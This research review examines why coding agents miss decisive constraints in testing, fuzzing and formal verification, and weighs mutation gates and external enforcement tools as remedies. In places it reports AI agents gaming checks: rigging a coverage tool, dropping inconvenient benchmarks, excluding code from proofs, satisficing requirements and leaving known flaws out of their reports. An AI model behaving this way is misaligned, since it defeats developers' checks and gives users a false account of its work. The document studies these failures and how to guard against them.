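The framework was much less reliable inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when the framework was in a 10-line prompt. When the same framework was in the 60-line prompt of an interview coaching product, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

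Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model's answer began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the framework, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those instructions or moving the framework. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, so the prompt's length may not have been the problem. Both studies used a single question and models from one company.

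Jo also never asked a question where walking was the right answer, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. A prompt that makes a model say "drive" more often would therefore look like an improvement whether or not it helped the model notice the constraint. Wu and colleagues' test has the same weakness. They found that telling models to check first whether a task was feasible raised the models' scores, but every task in the test was impossible, so we can't tell from the scores whether the instruction also makes models object to feasible tasks.

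Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three similar instructions on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, of about 4 percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first hardly changed how often it respected real constraints, but it applied constraints that weren't there about 5 percentage points more often.

### Do coding agents make the same mistake?

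None of these studies tested coding agents, so the connection is an analogy. In Luu's experiment, the word "fuzzing" may have suggested sending a program random data, just as the 50 metres suggested walking. The unstated constraint is that the data must reach the code where the bugs are, much as the car must reach the car wash.

The database that ran out of memory is perhaps a closer match, because the agent left some of the 8 GB free once the specification mentioned spare memory. Stating the constraint also helped in Li's experiment, mostly for models that had tended to miss it. For GPT-OSS-120B, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 12 percentage points more than adding an irrelevant clause of similar length.

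Other failures fit the analogy less well. In SpecGuardBench, agents received a requirement in writing and didn't have to infer it, but they still wrote poor checks for it. The agent that tested bit order with a palindrome had already identified bit order as a risk.

A coding agent also has chances to recover that a chat model lacks. It can rewrite code based on a wrong plan before the user sees it, whereas someone reading a chat reply may already have seen "Walk". It can also run its fuzzer and discover that the decoder rejects nearly every input. But if the fuzzer reports only crashes, the agent won't see these rejections and may mistake the absence of crashes for success. Luu's agents could run their programs and still mostly sent random bytes, though they may not have known how to fuzz a decoder well.

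Researchers could test the analogy by adapting Li's paired questions and asking an agent to fuzz two programs, one that counts the bytes in any file and one that decodes only valid Zstd files. Random bytes are adequate for the byte counter but not for the decoder. An agent that sent random bytes to both would be following the obvious meaning of "fuzzing". An agent that built structured inputs for both might only have learned a better habit. GPT-6 Astra's improved fuzzing in Luu's later experiment could be such a habit, since the agents had only the decoder to test.

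## Do agents lack knowledge of the technique or a hold on the goal?

An agent that responds to "use fuzzing" with random bytes may not know how to fuzz a program that accepts only structured input. It may know how but not consider the purpose of the fuzzing while writing the code. It may understand the technique and its purpose but be unable to build a working generator for a format as complex as Zstd. Or the user may never have said what the fuzzing should achieve. The Hacker News commenter thought a weak hold on the goal was more likely than missing knowledge.

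The explanations lead to different predictions about what would improve the agent's fuzzing:

| Explanation | What should help | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the technique | A tutorial or worked example | A reminder of what the tests are for |
| It knows the technique, but the goal doesn't guide how it uses it | Making fuzzing the whole task, or bringing up the goal as it writes the fuzzer | A tutorial |
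| It can't carry out the technique on this program | A simpler program or a stronger model | A tutorial or a reminder |
| Nobody told it the goal | One sentence saying what the fuzzing must achieve | A tutorial |

More than one explanation can be true, and the answer may vary by technique. An agent could know a lot about fuzzing but very little about Verus.

### How much is there to learn from?

The explanation that agents lack knowledge of the technique is most plausible for formal verification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports about 779 results for Dafny on GitHub, compared with more than 5 million repositories for popular languages like Java and Python. A model also has to learn to write specifications and proofs, and *Formal Disco* (2026) notes that much less natural data exists for these than for ordinary code. Verus has even less data than Dafny. *Reducing the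 Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) cites a project that collected almost all the open-source systems verified with Verus and found only eight.

The same paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can nevertheless write good Verus proofs for real systems. It suggests that the model draws on its knowledge of Rust, whose syntax Verus shares, and on general knowledge of verification. So a model can use a tool competently even when examples of it are scarce.

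Training on many examples doesn't guarantee competence. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write programs together with proofs. The models succeeded on 82.2 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. The paper attributes the low Lean score mostly to models having trained on Lean proofs of mathematical theorems, not proofs about code. The tools also differ in how much of a proof they find automatically, so training data can't explain all of the difference in scores.

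Luu's agents could write Verus proofs that the checker accepted, but they were bad at choosing what to prove. A participant in the Hacker News discussion described the same problem. Without guidance, the agent wrote a Verus specification that restated the existing program, and the user had to work hard to get specifications that described what the program was supposed to do. Claude then proved them easily, and the work exposed a few interesting bugs. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the results for the 123 libraries, where people had also chosen the property.

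Testing data is not scarce, but agents may learn the wrong habits from it. Another participant, who had tried agents with Hypothesis, found that they fixated on special floating-point values such as infinity, which were irrelevant to the business rules. The participant wondered whether the training examples contain too many such cases.

### What Luu's skills changed

If agents fail because they lack knowledge of the technique, a tutorial should help them. Luu tested this more or less directly with three public skills, which are instruction files that an agent can load for a kind of task.

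Teaching agents more about the Hegel library evidently didn't give them what they needed most. The official Hegel skill and its Rust reference come to more than 20,000 tokens, and agents used the skill in 157 of 160 runs. They wrote more tests than agents told only to use Hegel, but most of the extra tests checked that malformed input doesn't crash the decoder, or that decoding encoded data returns the original. Agents applied the second kind of test to parts of the decoder that were probably right already. The skill raised costs by 26 percent at medium effort and 41 percent at xhigh, and correctness fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

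The other two public skills are weaker evidence. Agents opened a skill from the security company Trail of Bits in only 108 runs. It recommends Proptest but suggests getting approval before adding a library. Nobody was there to approve, so agents didn't add Proptest.

The third skill comes from ECC, a collection with 250,000 GitHub stars, and tells agents to use test-driven development. It scored almost as well as Default, but only because of 16 agents that never opened it or opened it late. All 16 wrote fully correct decoders, while the agents that the skill influenced scored below average. Since agents chose whether and when to read the skill, those already doing well may have had less reason to open it.

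Luu also wrote a skill in about two minutes. In it, Luu asks agents to name likely mistakes before they write the decoder, and then to choose checks that would give a different result if the mistake were present. Luu also warns them against random inputs that all end in the same error, but doesn't explain any technique at length. This skill scored highest of the thirty conditions, and more of the agents using it wrote somewhat meaningful randomized tests. Luu thinks it did better than the public skills because it pushes agents away from their usual behaviour instead of teaching them something they mostly know.

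That is a reasonable reading, but one of thirty similar conditions had to come first, and luck could account for much of its lead. Agents also ignored parts of the skill, and almost never followed its instruction to work out a result again in a fresh context without reusing their own code. Because the skill describes both how to test and what the tests should accomplish, we can't tell from its score whether agents had been missing the technique or the goal.

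Agents given this skill correctly named the reversed bit order as a risk, but did no better on the hidden tests for it. The agent that tested bit order with a palindrome was one of them. It had identified the risk and had the skill's advice to prefer asymmetric examples, which would have exposed the bug. Missing knowledge is therefore hard to defend as an explanation for that run, and so is inability, because it is easy to write eight bits that aren't a palindrome. The agent failed to apply what it knew, but it is less clear whether it lost hold of the goal or just slipped.

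Agents told to "Audit and fuzz risky areas" were similarly better at predicting where bugs would be than at building tests that could find them. They targeted error-prone parts such as entropy coding, but mostly with invalid inputs.

### When testing is the whole task

If agents can't build a good input generator, they should fail even when that is their only job. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 up to an hour to write a generator for each of seven Java programs. The agent could read the source code, run two-minute fuzzing sessions and look at the inputs it had produced. They told it to reach as many branches of the program as possible and to keep refining the generator.

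The agents' generators reached significantly more branches than human-written ones on four of the seven programs. The most relevant is a library for BZip2, a compression format that, like Zstd, uses Huffman coding. The agents' generators built the header, checksums and coding tables, so the library received a valid compressed stream every time. The best version reached 148 percent more branches than the human generator. The human generator was a weak baseline because it produced purely random bytes, but most of Luu's fuzzing agents also settled for random bytes.

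Opus 4.5 is from a different company than Luu's GPT-5.6 Sol, so its success doesn't prove that Sol could do the same. But Sol generated structured inputs in 10 of 160 fuzzing runs, so inability is a weak explanation for the other 150.

Vikram and Padhye's agents had a finished program to test and a measure of progress on which random bytes would have scored badly. Luu's agents had to write the decoder too and had no such measure. Either difference could explain the different results.

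The agents' generators also did poorly on BCEL, a library for Java's compiled class files. BCEL's source code includes tools for constructing valid class files, and the human-written generator used them. The agents' generators instead wrote the files byte by byte. Many of these files failed early checks, and coverage was 54 percent below the human-written generator's. The agents had overlooked tools that were available to them, which is closer to lacking knowledge than to losing sight of the goal.

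With Closure, a JavaScript compiler, one version of the system made its generator worse in three of five attempts. The agent saw that its inputs weren't reaching the most important code, and tried to fix this by raising the share of inputs that compiled. To do this, it generated shorter, simpler programs, which covered less code. Even when testing was the entire task, the agent replaced its goal with something easier to improve.

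Agents have also found real bugs when asked to look for them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the better-scoring reports and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent worth reporting. The team submitted five bugs, and maintainers merged patches for three of them. One was in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

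The prompt gave the agent nearly everything that agents lack according to the competing explanations. It included a short guide to Hypothesis, a list of useful kinds of property, a statement that the agent's mission was to find genuine bugs, and an instruction to check that passing tests were meaningful. A similar prompt in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) makes the purpose even more explicit with a question about whether a test uses diverse inputs or "only uses trivial inputs". The results show that agents can use the technique well with this much help, but not which part of the help mattered.

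### Recognizing a problem without acting on it

Researchers say a model has a knowing-doing gap when it states or represents the right belief and then acts against it. If Luu's agents have this gap, teaching them more about testing would help them little.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91 percent of attempts when the similar code had the check, but in only 42 percent when it lacked it.

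The researchers then took flawed code by three other agents and asked each agent whether its own work contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9 percent of cases, though their original closing messages had almost never warned the user about it. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code in the project 76.5 percent of the time.

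So these agents often had the knowledge and didn't use it while writing code. But the 69.9 percent may overstate how much they knew, because the researchers asked them to look for bugs. The researchers also didn't ask the same question about code without the flaw, so it isn't clear how often an agent would have reported the flaw where there was none.

A general reminder to follow good security practice raised Sol's success from 42 to 68 percent in projects with unsafe code, and from 91 to 100 percent in projects with safe code. Stating the goal helped even without new technical information, but the unsafe code still influenced the agent.

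*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a design that meets a requirement, then justify choosing one that doesn't. In one task, a method had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields. It then chose a simpler design that could overwrite correct ones, and reasoned that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of 69 tests.

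When Wang and Zhang asked agents where they had decided to depart from a requirement, GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of 113 tasks. The count includes cases where the agent was still undecided, and the question may have prompted some of the reports. Still, an agent must have read a requirement to reinterpret it. Repeating the task description and asking Luna to check its plan for mistakes helped it solve only one more task out of 113, raising its success rate from 43.4 to 44.2 percent.

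### When the right diagnosis isn't enough

How much a failure to act worsens a result is hard to measure, because a poor result can also come from a poor diagnosis. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a business simulation to separate failures to act from failures of diagnosis. A model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden problems can occur, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and the model sees only noisy symptoms like longer waiting times. Each week it must write down what it thinks is happening before its order goes through. Another language model then checks whether the explanation names the real problem.

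To score the orders, the researchers compare the model's total cost with the costs of two other strategies. One is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every symptom. The other is a program that sees the same symptoms as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden problem, and picks the order that looks cheapest across about 200 simulated futures. The score is

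skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of program)

A model that does no better than the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the program scores 1. In one simulation, the rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, so Sonnet scored 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Simulations in which it beat the simple rule |
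|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at identifying problems, usually in the week they began, but their responses varied widely in quality. On average, Grok and DeepSeek would have done better by ignoring the symptoms. In one simulation, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then ordered 80 units, although the business sold about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

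In simulations with long disruptions, models ran out of stock in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which they had named a real problem. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that these rates are a poor measure of inaction, because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to exhaust the stock. Sonnet ran out of stock in 34 percent of the troubled weeks it diagnosed correctly and in 19 percent of those it didn't.

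The skill scores are better evidence, but they don't establish that the models lost track of their goal. A model could know that a port is congested and be trying to keep costs low, yet still miscalculate how much to order. The program had an advantage in that calculation because it knew the simulation's exact probabilities. The same ambiguity applies to Luu's agents, which could name bit order as a risk without having worked out which input would expose a mistake.

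Studies of when models use tools find a similar gap. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, examined four small open models that could call a calculator or a search engine. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activations whether it needed the tool for a question. When a model wrongly used or skipped the tool, its activations usually indicated the right choice. These results are hard to interpret for the same reason as the earlier ones, since a classifier can extract information that the model never uses.

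In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared what 18 models said they needed with what they did. In tasks where only some steps required a tool, GPT-5 scored 86 out of 100 for naming the right tools and 37 for using them. But in tasks that required no tools, GPT-4o scored 24 for naming and 46 for using, so its behaviour was better than its stated judgement. A model's answers when asked can therefore overstate or understate what it knows while working.

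The gap also appears when coding agents should give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.6 percent of runs that needed outside help had gathered enough evidence to show that they needed it, yet 33.5 percent continued until their budget ran out.

### When the user names the method but not the reason

A commenter on Hacker News put much of the blame on people, arguing that technical users tend to explain how they are doing something but not why. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which someone wants to do X, decides that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. For example, a person who wants a file's extension may ask how to get the last three characters of its name, which gives the wrong answer for `photo.jpeg`. A good colleague would ask what the characters are for, and the commenter said that agents usually handle such requests worse than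 a colleague does.

"Use QuickCheck" is a request of this kind. The user asks for a library because they want a correct decoder. Luu's agents worked alone, so they had nobody to ask.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions, partly supports the reply. In 44.1 percent of the cases where an agent had filled in an unclear request with a plausible but wrong interpretation, the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that scrolls endlessly instead of separate pages. But the largest category of problems, at 38.3 percent, was agents violating constraints that developers had set, sometimes even after repeated objections. Clearer requests would presumably help less with these violations.

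The lack of a stated goal also only partly explains the results of Luu's experiment. Every agent knew that it had to implement the whole specification, so the purpose of the program was clear even if the purpose of the fuzzing was not. If naming a method had distracted agents from that purpose, those in the Default condition, which named no method, should have tested well. They scored above average, but they relied on ordinary unit tests and often missed the same risky behaviour. Agents told to choose whatever technique suited the task also wrote mostly unit tests, and only a few tried limited fuzzing.

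The TestSuiteBench instructions stated what the tests were for, but the best agent still missed over 40 percent of the mutants, so an unstated goal can't explain those misses.

Other participants in the discussion disagreed about how common the problem is. One used a set of skills that makes the agent follow test-driven development. When asked for a screen with a "Send" button, the agent wrote a test that the button exists, added the button, and never tested when sending should be allowed or what happens if someone clicks twice. Another, who gave Claude only a one-line instruction to follow test-driven development, said it rarely wrote such tests and often broke the code on purpose to confirm that a test could fail.

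Experiments that add only the reason for an instruction and change nothing else are hard to find. Sun and colleagues' security reminder comes close, since it states an aim without explaining how to reach it. Their results suggest that stating an aim can help a lot and still not be enough.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Luu's task could be adapted to test whether agents lack knowledge of the technique or a hold on the goal. Every agent would be told to write a Zstd decoder and use fuzzing. The agents would be split into four equal groups. The first would get nothing more, the second would also get a worked example of structured fuzzing, the third would be told that their tests count only if they catch planted faults, and the fourth would get both the example and the statement about tests.

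The example should use a different format, such as PNG images, so that agents learn the technique without being given a generator for Zstd. Agents without the example should read an unrelated text of the same length, in case prompt length affects the result. All decoders would need the same interface so that researchers could run each agent's tests on a set of faulty decoders. The benchmark by Jing and colleagues is a useful precedent because it stores each planted bug as a separate patch that researchers can remove.

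The main measurements would be the share of agents that generate structured inputs and the share of planted faults that their tests catch. The table lists the predictions for both.

| Cause | Neither | Example only | Goal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the technique | Low | High | Low | High |
| The goal doesn't guide how it uses the technique | Low | Low | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
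| It can't carry out the technique on Zstd | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Nobody told it the goal | Low | Low | High | High |

An agent with a weak hold on the goal should improve only slightly when the prompt states the goal, because it may lose track of that sentence too. A slight improvement is hard to interpret, so the researchers should also copy some runs just before the agent writes its fuzzer. They could ask each copy what the fuzzing has to achieve and which inputs would achieve it, while the original run continues. If copies that never read about planted faults still answer "valid files that reach the entropy decoder", the agents already understood the goal but weren't using it.

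If all four groups did badly, the next step would be to give new agents a finished decoder and ask them only to fuzz it. If they succeeded, that would show that agents can fuzz a decoder, and suggest that the earlier groups neglected testing because it was part of a larger job.

The sentence about planted faults also reveals how agents will be scored and might simply make them work harder, so a fifth group could read only the purpose, for example "the fuzzing should find valid files that the decoder restores incorrectly".

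The experiment would need a model that fuzzes badly, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which used structured inputs in about 6 percent of its fuzzing runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.06)² ≈ 87 runs

The four main groups would take 348 runs, or about $1,200 at Luu's average cost for medium effort. Agents might also need both additions to improve at all. Confirming this would take about 132 runs per group if only the group with both additions improved, rising to 20 percent.

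## What helps agents keep the decisive constraint?

Developers can block some of these failures without knowing their cause by changing the checks an agent must pass before it finishes, what it sees while it works, or how people and agents divide the work. Controlled comparisons of these remedies are rare, and much of the evidence comes from people describing what worked for them.

### Making the purpose the thing checked

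Luu's agents made mutants by hand and could stop at any time. The TestSuiteBench agents knew that mutants would decide their score but never saw which ones survived. A mutation gate uses a tool to make the mutants and fails the build while any of them survive. Participants in the Hacker News discussion favoured the gate because an agent can ignore an instruction to test carefully but not a failed build.

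Anthropic illustrates property-based testing with two tests of a sorting function. The first checks that `[1, 3, 2]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]` and `[1, 0, -5]` becomes `[-5, 0, 1]`. The second generates lists of integers and checks only that the output is in order. Suppose an agent writes a correct function and these two tests. The gate replaces the function's body with "return an empty list" and reruns the tests, then does the same with two other faulty bodies. The last column shows a third test, which the agent hasn't written yet.

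| Body of the function | Two examples | Output is in order | Output has the same elements as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Return an empty list | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Return the input unchanged | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Sort, but drop duplicates | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The agent's two example tests catch the empty-list mutant, so a gate with only that mutant would let the agent finish. The mutant that drops duplicates survives both tests, so the agent has to write another test, similar to the third.

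*MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that helps with this step by marking each line of the program where a mutant survived. The marks distinguish lines that no test ran from lines that tests ran without detecting the fault. In the second case, the system prompts the agent to strengthen its checks, but the problem may be the inputs instead. The order test probably tried lists with duplicates but checked the results too weakly, while the examples had a strong check but no duplicates.

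A mutation-testing gate that requires only a percentage of mutants to be killed can pass tests that miss the decisive constraint. If the tests kill 19 of 20 mutants, they score 95 percent even if the survivor is the one that drops duplicates. One participant in the discussion therefore allows no survivors. That rule is hard to apply because some mutants are equivalent, meaning they produce the same output as the original code. In a simple insertion sort, for example, changing `>` to `>=` moves equal integers past each other but leaves the output the same, so no test can kill that mutant. Someone has to excuse it, preferably not the agent, which could also excuse a mutant that exposes a real gap in the tests.

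The choice of mutants matters even more. Egashira and colleagues required each mutant to break a rule for a whole class of inputs, in a way that a programmer plausibly might. Dropping duplicates would qualify, but giving a wrong answer only for `[3, 1, 3]` would not. Who chooses the mutants also matters. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026), an outsider who hadn't seen the test data specified ten new faults after a set of twelve checks had been frozen. The checks caught five. They would probably catch more than half of ordinary faults, because the outsider was trying to defeat them. Still, a developer who tries a gate only on the faults it was built to catch will overrate it.

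A gate can also be broken without anyone noticing. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of hardware-design benchmarks, describes two mistakes in its own gate. The gate counted mutants that didn't compile as killed, although the tests had never run on them. And if the hidden test files were missing, every mutant would fail with the same set-up error, so the gate could report a perfect score. Running the tests on the correct program first exposes the second mistake, because that program would fail too. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) requires every test to pass twice on the unchanged program before its kills count.

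These studies score tests and gates by the planted faults they catch. The studies don't measure how much more often an agent delivers a correct program when it has to pass such a gate.

For a proof, a similar gate tests the specification. Vempaty and colleagues' system already checks that a postcondition refers to the specification, and the benchmark they used also runs postconditions on wrong answers. A sorting postcondition that accepts `[1, 3]` as the result for `[3, 1, 3]` is too weak, even if the proof is valid. The precondition also needs a check, because an agent that assumes "no number occurs twice" can prove a function correct even though it drops duplicates.

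*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a check that tries a list of required inputs and rejects any claim whose precondition excludes one of them. In a task about a loop that adds numbers, two agents proved their claims only for *N* ≤ 0. Both proofs were valid, but the check rejected them because they didn't cover positive numbers.

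Regehr generalizes this approach to executable oracles, meaning any program that can judge some aspect of the agent's work, and advises adding them until the agent has almost no freedom left to do the job badly. Regehr argues that the C compiler wouldn't have had its 34 bugs if its developers had included Csmith and YARPGen, two generators of C test programs, in the agent's testing loop.

Codex was "not great" at writing transfer functions without tools to measure their soundness and precision. When Regehr gave it those tools, its functions were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler or from the research group's own automated methods. This is an expert's experience, not a controlled comparison, but the agent and the kind of task were the same. The functions were rather large because no oracle limited their size.

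### Keeping the constraint present

Some constraints, such as a rule against deleting emails, have to hold throughout a task, so a check at the end is too late. One remedy is to repeat the rule. Restoring a rule after compaction ended the violations in Chen's experiment and reduced them in the study of email deletions. Both experiments restored the rule at only one point, so they don't show whether repeating it at intervals would prevent the gradual decay that Gamage found, or how often a user would have to repeat it.

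A tool outside the context can store and enforce the constraint instead. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm that had to move objects, with a prompt that prohibited touching an obstacle. The agents often mentioned the obstacle in their reasoning and then hit it.

The researchers added a tool that stores the obstacle's position and rejects any route the agent proposes that comes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent has to plan again until the tool accepts a route. A second tool guides how the arm grasps or releases an object next to the obstacle. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra over 320 attempts per row.

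| Tools added | Completed the task | Never moved the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Grasping | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Route | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Both | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

This is a large effect, and GPT-5.5 improved in a similar way. Stating the constraint was not enough, and enforcing it at each movement worked much better. Besides keeping track of the obstacle, the tools gave the agent a method for planning a path around it, which probably explains why it completed more tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that a growing context weakens the constraint, but they did not vary its length. Testing a version that only reminded the agent of the obstacle before each movement would help separate these effects.

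The agents in the first row already had a library of movement skills, learned in scenes without obstacles. When the obstacle was close to the target, GPT-6 Astra completed the task safely in 30.6 percent of attempts without the library and 11.9 percent with it. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent replayed a stored skill when one fitted and reasoned about the obstacle mainly when it had to plan a movement from scratch. A skill file for programming might do similar harm if it contains a procedure that leaves out the task's constraint.

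For the developer who told an agent not to modify existing code, the equivalent tool would be a script that keeps a list of protected files and rejects any change to them.

### Changing how the work is done

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The agents were first Codex with GPT-5.5 and later Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp combined proofs with published test cases, connections to independently written programs, and human review. The prover accepted all 49,280 of the statements it had to check, but the other layers still found faults:

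| Fault | What it passed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent told the prover to assume statements it couldn't prove | The prover | Human review |
| An encryption routine always used the encoding for its smallest setting | All proofs, and the published tests for that setting | Published tests for the larger settings |
| The agent swapped two fields when deriving keys for SSH, a protocol for secure connections | All proofs, and the opening exchange with another program | The first encrypted message to that program |

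The last fault shows why the other program has to be independent. The correct key is a hash of *K*, *H*, *X* and a session number, in that order, but the agent put *X* before *H*. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong key and been able to decrypt each other's messages. OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people wrote, derived the correct key and so could not decrypt the messages from the agent's program.

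Philipp didn't run the project without these layers, so the study doesn't measure how much they helped. But each layer exposed something the proofs had missed. Google's experience with two bug-finding tools also favours combining methods. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months a language-model system found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and a fuzzer found 37, with a 25 percent overlap. A separate experiment put the overlap at about 60 percent, but even then each tool would find many bugs that the other wouldn't.

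Written guidance has a weaker record. Zhai and colleagues collected procedures from earlier verification failures, such as how to check that a proof covers all the required inputs. They tested the procedures on 31 programs in a language with changed symbols, where a minus sign might mean addition. One group of agents received only the acceptance rules, a second received the rules and generic advice, and a third received the rules and the procedures. The advice and the procedures were each 2,145 tokens long.

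| Model | Rules only | Rules and generic advice | Rules and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The Luna agent with the procedures was the only one that covered positive numbers in the task about adding numbers, but the only one that left them out in another task. Following the procedures also seems to have cost more. DeepSeek reached its budget limit of $0.10 per attempt 23 times with the procedures, compared with 14 times in each of the other groups. The lead of Luu's short skill could also be due to chance.

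A reviewer in a fresh context doesn't see the reasoning that misled the first agent. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes how the database company Materialize starts a new agent session to review each proposed code change, and reports success in finding bugs. This is one company's account, and Luu's runs with a separate reviewer showed no such benefit.

Reviewers can also make code worse. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had several models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them, without telling them whether there were any. The models consistently reported bugs in correct programs and broke correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. Suppose each round breaks 10 percent of the correct programs and repairs 5 percent of the faulty ones. If 80 of 100 programs are correct at the start, 8 break and 1 is repaired, which leaves 73 correct. If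 the rates stayed the same, that number would keep falling towards 33, where each round would repair as many programs as it broke.

A narrower review did much better. Zhai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol audit 24 packages of programs and proofs. All the proofs passed, but half of the packages had a planted defect, such as a rule that skipped a faulty program and supplied the right result. The completed audits found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76 percent. An audit against a stated requirement may produce fewer invented bugs than an open request to fix whatever is wrong, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

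Some measurements suggest that correction by a person after the first attempt helps. Naming the failing test helped Cuadron and Gupta's agents repair their misses, and correct guidance helped a little with Mierczuk's security patches. A person can also turn a correction into a lasting check. In Zhai's project, one proof relied on a definition of whitespace that included only four of the 29 characters Python treats as whitespace. The researchers corrected the definition to include all 29 and wrote an instruction to compare such tables in full. They haven't measured whether that instruction helps with later tasks.

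Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. For example, a sorting function might return an empty list. The simplest methods worked best, which is a reason to try a plain request before building a complicated workflow. But the comparison is about finding bugs, so it doesn't show that a plain request is enough to stop an agent from introducing them.

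Other experience suggests the opposite. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes programmers whose testing with agents uncovered bugs they didn't find by just asking Codex or Claude to audit the code. Two of them also found bugs in major browsers and in the HTML specification. These are anecdotes from people who know a lot about testing, whereas Anthropic compared methods directly.

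### Isn't every gate a new proxy?

A gate is still a proxy, so an agent can pass it without serving its purpose. Suppose the sorting agent adds a test that compares the function's source code with a saved copy. Every mutant changes the source code, so this test kills them all and the mutation score reaches 100 percent, even though the test never sorts a list.

The gate can exclude that trick by also making harmless changes, such as renaming a variable, and requiring the tests to pass. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies gates for agents that work in a loop, the gates accepted no faulty versions and rejected none of 62 harmless ones, which shows that they weren't simply rejecting everything.

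A mutation gate can't reveal that the original program is wrong, so the expected answers have to come from another source. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends comparing a fast program with a slow, simple version of the same algorithm. If a bug escapes the fuzzer, matklad changes the fuzzer until it can find that bug and related ones, and only then fixes the program. The simple version must be independent, because Luu's agents tended to put the same mistake in both versions.

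Gates are hardest to cheat when the easy way to satisfy one violates another. Suppose a sorting function must return its output in order and keep every element of the input. Returning an empty list satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, and returning the unsorted input does the reverse. Regehr's tools for soundness and precision work the same way, because a transfer function is easier to make precise if it doesn't have to be sound.

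The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Regehr has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks and rig the tool that measures coverage. After Philipp banned the agent from assuming unproved statements, it began excluding code from the proof instead. Philipp couldn't automatically ban these exclusions because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

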